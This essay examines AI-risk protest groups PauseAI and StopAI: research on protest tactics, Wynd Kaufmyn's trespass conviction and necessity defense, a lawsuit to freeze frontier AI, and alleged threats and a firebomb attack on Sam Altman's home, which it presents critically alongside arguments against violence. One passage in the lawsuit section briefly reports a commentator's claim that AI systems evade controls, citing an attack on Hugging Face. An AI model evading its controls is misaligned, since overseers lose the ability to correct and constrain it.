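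The 3.5 percent figure also comes from very few cases, because hardly any campaigns get that big. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth identified two that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. She warned that the figure describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee success. Most successful campaigns never reached the threshold. Crowd size may also partly reflect success rather than cause it, since people are more likely to join a campaign that seems to be winning.

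Even if the rule held perfectly, it wouldn't favour StopAI over PauseAI. Chenoweth and Stephan counted both lawful marches and illegal sit-ins as nonviolent, so their comparison can't show that breaking the law works better than obeying it. It supports avoiding violence, which is already a rule in both groups. Lawful protests might make it easier to reach 12 million people, because parents with jobs and mortgages can join a march with little risk of arrest.

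In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests. Participants supported movements less when their protests were more disruptive or harmful, such as when they blocked traffic, partly because participants felt they had less in common with the protesters. But these tactics also tend to get more attention, so a StopAI blockade might make more people aware of the danger while leaving fewer willing to join.

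StopAI's blockades might still help PauseAI through the radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this effect in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, the blockades should help PauseAI more than StopAI's call for a permanent ban does.

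Real protests provide similar evidence. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for several days. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose by roughly three percentage points. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month may have caused part of the change.

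Elmore seems to accept some of this. *Explaining the Joke* summarises her case for public advocacy, including the claim that fringe groups don't harm moderate ones. Her expelling Kirchner and Reichstadter is consistent with that claim, because a moderate group looks moderate only if people can see that the radicals aren't part of it.

None of these studies concerns AI, and there seems to be no study yet of whether AI protests change opinions or policy. When the first AI protests took place in 2023, *Go Mobilize* had to draw lessons from protests against genetically modified crops. It concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because AI protesters lacked political allies. They have more allies now, including the sponsors of two bills to ban superintelligence, but it isn't clear that protests won them over.

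The comparison with climate protest also has limits. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* pointed out that AI safety lacks the scientific consensus that climate campaigners have, and compared blockading an AI office to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. Most people in the climate studies already knew about global warming and had an opinion on it. Someone who first hears about superintelligence from a protester chained to a door may decide that the whole idea is odd, including PauseAI's version.

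The two groups' similar names make this more likely. In the experiments, participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups, but a commuter who sees "Stop AI" one week and "PauseAI" the next might not notice the difference. After someone attacked Altman's house in April 2026, reporters questioned both groups together, and Elmore complained that people were smearing PauseAI by connecting it to the attack. Each StopAI action gives PauseAI more reason to check its signs and keep the sidewalk clear.

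## Did the necessity defense work for StopAI?

It didn't. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, one of StopAI's lead organisers, of four misdemeanors for blocking OpenAI's doors, and she went to jail in August. The necessity defense is the claim that a crime was justified because it was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can fairly easily show that they were sincere, but it is much harder to show that the danger was immediate or that they had no legal way to fight it.

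### The chained doors

Kaufmyn taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. Like Reichstadter, she was an experienced protester before she campaigned against AI. According to NDTV, she had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of the blockade. On 22 February 2025, StopAI members put a chain on the front door of OpenAI's offices, locked it with a large padlock and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them.

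Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner all faced charges. StopAI had wanted a trial like this for months. It had announced on an events page that Kirchner and Reichstadter would go on trial on 6 January 2025 for twice blocking an entrance to an OpenAI office and once blocking a road outside another, in September and October 2024. They planned to plead necessity on the grounds that OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". The group expected a postponement, and Kaufmyn became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco.

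### Altman's subpoena

StopAI wanted Sam Altman as a witness because he has said much of what the defense needed to prove. Before her trial, Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us".

The public defender's office confirmed that the subpoena was genuine. Its investigators had already tried several times to deliver it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal, according to Futurism's *Legal Trouble*. Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw it out. On 21 November 2025, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the judge who would preside over the trial, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

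The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it, but Altman doesn't appear to have testified. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had supported SB 1047, did testify for the defense. He argued that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to give rigorous guarantees of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

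### Verdict and sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge does not require a riot, because the same section of California's penal code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police order them to leave.

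Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues". The district attorney's announcement doesn't contradict her, since it came out before the sentencing. Some reports in August still listed the charge among Kaufmyn's convictions, but they may have relied on that announcement. Mishaan's account is plausible, because the law on interfering with a business exempts constitutionally protected activity. If she is right, three convictions remained, and the judge dismissed the other charge to protect free speech, without ruling on the dangers of AI.

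Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She was sentenced to 14 days, but credit for time in custody left her about seven to serve, starting on 14 August. She could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order, but it isn't clear whether Kaufmyn appealed against the convictions.

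Several outlets called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI, which is true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence after a conviction. Reichstadter had already been jailed without bond in December 2025, before any trial. He was free by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke at her press conference. Kirchner missed the hearing on 21 November, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. He had since disappeared. Neither man had stood trial by the time Kaufmyn was sentenced, and there is no clear record of what became of the charges against them.

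StopAI hoped to turn the trial into a referendum on AI. About 20 members came to the press conference on the first day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn's jailing attracted far more attention, partly because it came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Democracy Now! played a recording of her speaking from jail and then interviewed ControlAI's Connor Leahy, who told viewers to contact their lawmakers.

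### What Kaufmyn had to prove

California judges explain the defense to juries with a standard text, Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant has to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts didn't create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. She actually believed her acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
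5. A reasonable person would have believed this too.
6. She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

The jury must find each of these more likely than not, but the chance of extinction itself doesn't have to be above 50 percent. If a ship had a 10 percent chance of sinking in the next hour, most people would call it an emergency.

Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had never worked for OpenAI, could easily show that she hadn't contributed to the emergency. An OpenAI engineer who chained the same door might have had more trouble showing that.

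She could also show that she believed in the danger. From jail, she said that AI systems would "eventually take control and, ultimately, may kill all of us". This is milder than StopAI's old figure of more than 99 percent, and she spent more of the statement on surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza. But a defendant also has to believe that her act was necessary to prevent the harm. Someone who blocks a door to stop a dangerous project meets that condition more easily than someone who does it to get on the news. StopAI's members had given both reasons for their blockades.

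A very high p(doom) makes it easier to prove that a belief was sincere, but it may make it harder to prove that the belief was reasonable. A jury could easily accept that a reasonable person worries about extinction, because many AI researchers and the heads of the leading companies do. A defendant who insists on 99 percent asks the jury to go much further than most experts do, and gains little by it. Russell's evidence could support only part of what she had to prove, because he could explain why AI is dangerous but had no expertise on whether it was necessary to padlock OpenAI's door.

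Belief in doom seems to help the defense most when comparing dangers. A chained front door could trap people in a fire, and the district attorney accused the protesters of endangering public safety. But if the blockade cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion (an invented figure), it would save eight lives on average among the eight billion people alive, probably more than the chain put at risk. The same arithmetic would excuse far worse crimes than trespassing, so courts have good reason to insist on the other conditions.

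### Why p(doom) doesn't make an emergency

The standard instruction uses the word "emergency", but California's appeal courts have been more specific. One required "a significant and imminent evil", in a passage quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*. Reichstadter also used the word "imminent" in December 2025, claiming a right "to stop an imminent threat to our lives", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

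A probability of doom without a date doesn't measure how imminent the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 90 percent and spreads it evenly over that time. The chance on any given day is then about 1 in 4,000. For someone whose ten-year estimate is 10 percent, it is about 1 in 36,500. Although the first estimate is nine times the second, neither person could have said on 22 February 2025 that people in San Francisco were about to die.

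StopAI has a better argument than this calculation suggests, because the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster itself. If a ship is heading for a reef and takes an hour to turn, a passenger who seizes the wheel an hour before impact is acting in an emergency. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's case thinks AI is like this, because they believe nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was built. But Kaufmyn would still have had to show that the last chance was close in February 2025. Kirchner expected disaster soon, but Remmelt Ellen described a much slower extinction, which would not be an emergency even if it were nearly certain.

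The jury also had hindsight. Jurors are legally required to judge what was reasonable at the time of the act, but by June 2026 they had seen OpenAI continue its work for more than 15 months without causing human extinction.

### Were there legal alternatives?

The police had offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative, which was to protest on the sidewalk a few feet away. That was hardly less adequate than blocking the doorway. She could reply that a sidewalk protest wouldn't have stopped anybody from building AI, but the blockade didn't stop them either.

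Defendants can also argue that asking the authorities for help would have been useless. In the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3*, the defendant cited a rule that excuses a crime if the peril is imminent and there is no time to turn to the authorities "or such resort would be futile". In the case summarised in LexPlug's *People v. Miceli*, the judge could refuse the necessity instruction partly because the defendant hadn't shown that complaining to the police would have been futile. StopAI has a point here, because the police couldn't have helped Kaufmyn when the activity StopAI objects to, building powerful AI, was legal.

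Politicians could have helped, though they were unlikely to do so quickly. StopAI's founders thought the government had proved itself useless by ignoring public opinion, but it may still have been open to persuasion. PauseAI US and ControlAI were lobbying legislators during the same months. After her conviction, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". If that is true, it was probably also true in 2025.

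A high p(doom) doesn't determine whether the necessity defense works, just as it doesn't determine the choice of tactics in general. StopAI would have had to prove that lobbying had almost no chance of working and that the blockade had a real chance.

### Did the jury consider necessity?

In California, a judge must let the jury consider the necessity defense if the defendant requests it and there is "substantial evidence" for it, meaning evidence a reasonable jury could find sufficient. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF at the start of the trial that her lawyer would argue necessity, but it wasn't certain the judge would allow it. She expected the trial to last about ten days if he did.

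IBTimes UK and David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with StopAI, both said that the jury rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary. Krueger spoke at her press conference on the first day, so he probably followed the case closely, but he wasn't her lawyer. The district attorney's announcement doesn't mention necessity, and neither the court nor Mishaan has clearly confirmed in public that the jury received the necessity instruction.

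Russell's testimony suggests that the jury was allowed to consider necessity. Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict because of what he had said, so the jury must have heard him, and an AI researcher's testimony would have little bearing on whether someone chained a door. But judges sometimes hear the evidence and then refuse to instruct the jury on necessity. In the 2016 trial of the "Delta 5", five climate activists who had blocked an oil train in Washington State, the defense's experts testified in front of the jury. The judge then told the jurors not to consider necessity, because the activists had other ways to pursue their cause. If Kaufmyn's jurors did receive the instruction, the verdict means that some part of the case for an AI emergency didn't persuade them. Otherwise, it shows only that she blocked the door.

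### Other protesters who tried it

The table compares Kaufmyn's case with five earlier ones. Schoon was about foreign policy, and the rest were about climate change.

| Case | Protest | Was the defense available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Schoon, 1991 | Disrupting a tax office | No | Convictions upheld |
| Washington State, 2016 | Blocking an oil train | Judge heard evidence, then refused | Guilty of trespass, not guilty of obstructing a train |
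| Boston, 2018 | Obstructing a gas pipeline | Yes, before a judge alone | Not responsible |
| Minnesota, 2018 | Closing oil pipeline valves | Yes, but the trial ended too early | Acquitted for lack of evidence |
| Washington State, 2021 | Blocking coal and oil trains | No | State supreme court ruled it out before trial |
| Kaufmyn, 2026 | Chaining OpenAI's door | Probably | Guilty on four counts |

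*United States v. Schoon* is the most discouraging case for StopAI. In 1989 about 30 people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood around and chanted against American spending in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that people can never plead necessity for "indirect" civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one they object to. The court reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a harm, that a symbolic protest is unlikely to prevent anything by itself, and that people can always petition Congress.

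The *Schoon* ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, and it only partly fits a blockade of OpenAI. Kaufmyn wasn't protesting against a policy of Congress, and she physically blocked the people whose work she feared. The protesters in Tucson obstructed tax officials, not the people fighting in El Salvador. But nobody at StopAI thought that one locked door would prevent superintelligence by itself. It could do so only by moving other people to act, and the judges in *Schoon* considered that kind of protest too remote from its goal. California also denies the defense to people who interfere with someone else's constitutional rights, such as protesters at an abortion clinic, although it isn't obvious that developing AI is a constitutional right.

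StopAI cites the Boston case, which went much better. Thirteen people had tried to stop construction of a gas pipeline, and in March 2018 a judge found them not responsible because of necessity. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors had reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which are closer to parking tickets than to crimes, so there was no jury. The judge's decision isn't binding on any other court. The pipeline ran near a quarry where crews used explosives, so the protesters could point to a local danger as well as climate change.

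Climate defendants have two other advantages over Kaufmyn. Global warming has already done measurable damage, and scientists largely agree on its cause. Even so, the Washington Supreme Court ruled against a pastor who had blocked trains, essentially because people always have legal alternatives to breaking a valid law. If a court takes that view, a defendant's estimate of the danger makes no difference.

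### The judge who kept extinction out

Russell also testified for Elon Musk in 2026, in a civil case accusing OpenAI of betraying its origins as a charity. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred him from discussing extinction. When Musk's lawyer told her that "we all could die because of AI", she replied that this wasn't a trial about AI safety, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

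The two cases don't conflict. Musk had to show that OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity, which OpenAI could have done whether or not AI was going to kill anyone. Talk of extinction might also have swayed the jurors on that unrelated question. For Kaufmyn, who was on trial for trespassing in a case over a padlock, the danger was part of the defense. StopAI was therefore right that her trial was a better place to hear about human extinction than Musk's $150 billion lawsuit. But neither court had to decide how likely extinction is. The jury in Musk's case found only that he had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

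### The lawsuit to freeze AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn had been convicted, to halt frontier AI development. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI are not among the plaintiffs. Nagle (2026) published the documents in *Just the Docs* on the website Just Security.

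The four nonprofits want the court to forbid these companies from developing or deploying any AI more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from running research into more capable AI on their own. The order would impose a pause on the five companies but not on their competitors in China. Two months earlier, the Alliance for Secure AI had called for something "more measured" than the Sanders and Casar bill.

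The complaint quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe, but its legal basis is more ordinary. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment. The nonprofits don't need to prove that doom is nearly certain, but they do have to persuade a judge that an old consumer law lets him stop an entire field of research. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property because of an unfair practice, which is a difficulty when the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

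Hetzscholdt, a technology commentator, thinks the nonprofits have good evidence that AI systems evade controls, with the attack on Hugging Face as the main example, but a weaker case for the court order they want. He points out that people may be able to control a system they don't fully understand. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers also doubt that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

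Other plaintiffs have asked for similar orders. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking among other things to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it could ensure that the AI shared human values.

These lawsuits came too late to affect Kaufmyn's case, because the question was what she could have done in February 2025. But in June 2023, early enough to be relevant, anonymous plaintiffs had asked a federal court to temporarily freeze development of OpenAI's products, citing "catastrophic risk to humanity" as well as stolen data, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. StopAI could say that suing hadn't worked, since OpenAI kept developing the products, but a prosecutor could say the lawsuit showed that people who feared AI knew they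 could go to court.

The next protester who chains a door will have a harder time arguing necessity while a judge is considering whether to order a freeze, because a legal alternative is still pending. If the judge refuses, the effect on the defense will depend on the reason. A finding of no immediate danger would also undermine the protester's claim of an emergency, since much the same evidence would support the freeze and the defense. It would help a future defendant more if the judge accepted the danger but said that only lawmakers can act, because one legal alternative would clearly have failed. The prosecutor would then point to Congress as another, since Sanders and Casar have a bill there.

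## Does belief in near-certain doom make violence more likely?

Belief in near-certain doom may make violence more likely for a few people, but there are too few cases to say by how much. In November 2025, callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of StopAI, had threatened to murder OpenAI employees. In April 2026, a man who had posted in PauseAI's and StopAI's online forums allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. There is no record of a conviction in either case. PauseAI and StopAI both condemn violence, and believing in near-certain doom isn't enough to justify it.

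### Why certainty might weaken restraint

People who lose a political argument usually accept it because they can try again later. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone within a few years doesn't expect to get many more tries. Prison also deters people less if they expect to die soon anyway. And if they believe one killing could save eight billion people, they might think it is justified. StopAI used a mild form of this reasoning to justify peaceful lawbreaking, but someone else could use it to justify violence.

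A City Journal commentary argues that belief in near-certain doom makes violence more likely, saying that StopAI and the fringes of the anti-AI movement give a troubled person's fixation "a moral rationale".

A high p(doom) isn't enough to make violence seem reasonable. A person would also have to think that disaster is close, that lawful methods have failed, and that violence would help. StopAI's founders said they believed the first two. The third doesn't follow from them, and people who are sure of doom have the most reason to judge correctly whether violence would help.

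### The case against violence

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, opposes private violence and thinks it wouldn't work. He argued in "AGI Ruin" that even if the leading companies chose to stop, others would eventually build superintelligence. An attack on one executive would do far less to prevent this than the leading companies stopping, because the executive's company would still have its chips, models and nearly all its staff.

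Critics often quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay against him because it asked states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. He replied that he was describing how governments should enforce a treaty, not inviting individuals to attack anyone. This distinction has a practical basis. Unlike a lone attacker, governments can restrain every developer at once through a treaty and can announce in advance what they will use force against, so companies can avoid an attack by obeying the rules. The distinction may mean less to someone who has given up on governments, as StopAI's founders had, but even that person can't stop developers in other countries by attacking one in San Francisco.

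PauseAI also argues in its code of conduct that violence would undermine its message. When Altman's house was attacked, for example, Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, she told Goldman. When she landed, reporters were asking her about a firebomb. A treaty needs the support of politicians, who have good reason to avoid a movement they associate with attacks. Attacks also give companies more reason to watch peaceful campaigners. Five months after the attack on Altman's house, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on one such effort in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*.

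The moral argument is that attacking people is wrong however much is at stake. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives a version of it, saying that the group exists because everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". But some philosophers think that killing an innocent person is wrong even when it would do somewhat more good than harm, yet could be permissible to prevent a catastrophe, which human extinction would surely be.

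Even on that view, the person has to be right that the catastrophe is coming and that the killing would prevent it. In a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people good at finding noble reasons for doing what serves themselves. Someone whose reasoning ends in a terrible act should therefore suspect the reasoning, especially, it seems, when it rests on a forecast about which experts disagree so widely.

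### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

StopAI said publicly that Kirchner assaulted another member in the week of 17 November 2025 because that person wouldn't give him access to the group's money. Goldman names the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and writes that Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute. StopAI said Hall came to fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group said it kept Kirchner from the money, told the police and expelled him. It also said he had accepted responsibility when members met him later that day, and that they were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November.

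The next morning, members found his home unlocked and empty. He missed his court hearing that day, and callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco to "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place.

StopAI said it had warned security staff at the major American companies developing superintelligence, though it wasn't aware of any specific threat. The callers had told police something somewhat different, but they may have known something the group didn't. Remmelt Ellen wrote that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind, and added, "I hope he's alive," according to Techdirt. In early December, police were still looking for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed and dangerous.

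StopAI's statement also told Kirchner that members cared about him and that he hadn't yet done anything he couldn't come back from. It ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader of *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought this ending was badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might hurt them. In the same discussion, PauseAI US said its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". City Journal, though hostile to StopAI's ideas, gave the group credit for alerting the police.

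Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman, and there is no clear report of him since. He doesn't appear to have attacked anyone at OpenAI. The assault and the threat remain allegations, and he has not given his side in public.

His beliefs may well have mattered, but he had feared that doom was close for at least a year while protesting peacefully, so they can't fully explain what changed that November. By then he was in a dispute over money and the group's direction, and he was facing trial.

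### The attack on Altman's house

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), he was carrying a document of his own in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors and presented his attack as proof of his commitment.

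The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that fear of extinction had probably driven the attacker. If so, the attack is the strongest case for worrying that belief in near-certain doom leads to violence, although it isn't clear whether he thought extinction was nearly certain or merely likely.

He had some contact with both PauseAI and StopAI. PauseAI says that he joined its public chat forum on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could equally describe a protest or an attack. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and never attended an event. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped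 when the group realised investigators might need them.

StopAI says he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. This was several months before the attack.

Both groups and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

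Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. Days after the attack, his public defender said he was autistic and had been in a mental health crisis, according to Associated Press' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). She also accused prosecutors of overcharging him. By July, she was describing his condition during the attack as acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but she wasn't seeking it then. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and its outcome isn't clear.

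### Other incidents in April 2026

Several other threats and attacks came within weeks, and fear of extinction doesn't seem to explain most of them. Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) and The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) covered a possible shooting near Altman's house two days after the firebomb. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described two incidents involving Anthropic and reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against its staff and OpenAI's.

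| Date | Incident | Apparent motive | Known link to the groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door | Opposition to a data centre | None | No arrest by late October |
| 10 April | Firebomb at Altman's house, threats at OpenAI | Probably fear of extinction | Posted in two public forums | Pleaded not guilty |
| 12 April | Gunfire near Altman's house | Police gave none | None | Two arrests, later outcome unclear |
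| 15 April | Man told an Anthropic guard that an executive was "going to be killed" | Said he wanted to warn someone | None | No arrest |
| April | Online threat against the children of Anthropic staff | Anger over an alleged theft | None | Unclear |

People can turn to violence over AI for local reasons, without believing in doom. The Indianapolis attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The attack came five days after a city commission approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre. The councillor supported the project, while residents worried about pollution and the centre's use of water and electricity.

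### Does talk of doom incite people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks talk of near-certain doom can make violence more likely, even when the speaker opposes violence. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than humans. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

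If that sign is true, though, people need to know. Doctors tell patients about a deadly disease even though a frightened patient might do something desperate, but they choose their words carefully and explain what can be done. Campaigners can likewise keep the condition "if anyone builds it" in their warnings, and avoid accusations like that of the StopAI protester who called people murderers.

PauseAI argues that groups like it make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, a StopAI leader, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama fits this account fairly well, since he had read the forums but never joined a campaign. Kirchner doesn't, because he had helped to found a protest group and spent more than a year in it, although his colleagues did report him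 to the police.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups. He warned against treating people who want regulation or a pause like those who want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks ignoring such people can feed resentment, as he says it did with the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to breaking machines in the 19th century.

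The AI industry may also make violence more likely. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone and that nobody can stop it gives listeners reason to be afraid and to despair of politics, whereas PauseAI at least tells them that politics can work.

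### What so few cases can show

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) examined the record of anti-AI violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Exame, the study classed the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's house as terrorism, and concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism. But it found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign.

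Two attacks can't show how dangerous a belief is. Suppose that 100,000 people believe in near-certain doom, and one of them attacks somebody in a given year (both numbers are invented). The best estimate of the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000 per believer, but because it is based on a single attack, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million. Researchers would also need to know how often similar people without the belief attack someone, which they can't learn by studying only the attackers.

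The anti-abortion movement is older and provides more data. Many millions of Americans believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of people in their country every year. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, counts 11 murders by anti-abortion extremists since 1977. Nearly everyone who holds this belief has therefore been peaceful, but a few have killed for it. The comparison is imperfect because people who oppose abortion don't usually expect to die from it themselves.

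Research on lone attackers also suggests that illness and ideology can both help explain an attack. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared 119 lone terrorists with a similar number who had belonged to groups, and found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among the lone terrorists, who also had political motives. If Moreno-Gama did carry out the attack, he could have been psychotic and still have chosen his target because of what he had read about AI.

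In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert found that other people usually knew beforehand something about a lone attacker's grievance, beliefs or plans. That was true of Kirchner, whose colleagues called the police, and to a lesser degree of Moreno-Gama, whose question about violence was a possible warning sign. StopAI's firm answer kept talk of violence off its forum, but after Moreno-Gama stopped posting, nobody there could tell what he was thinking.
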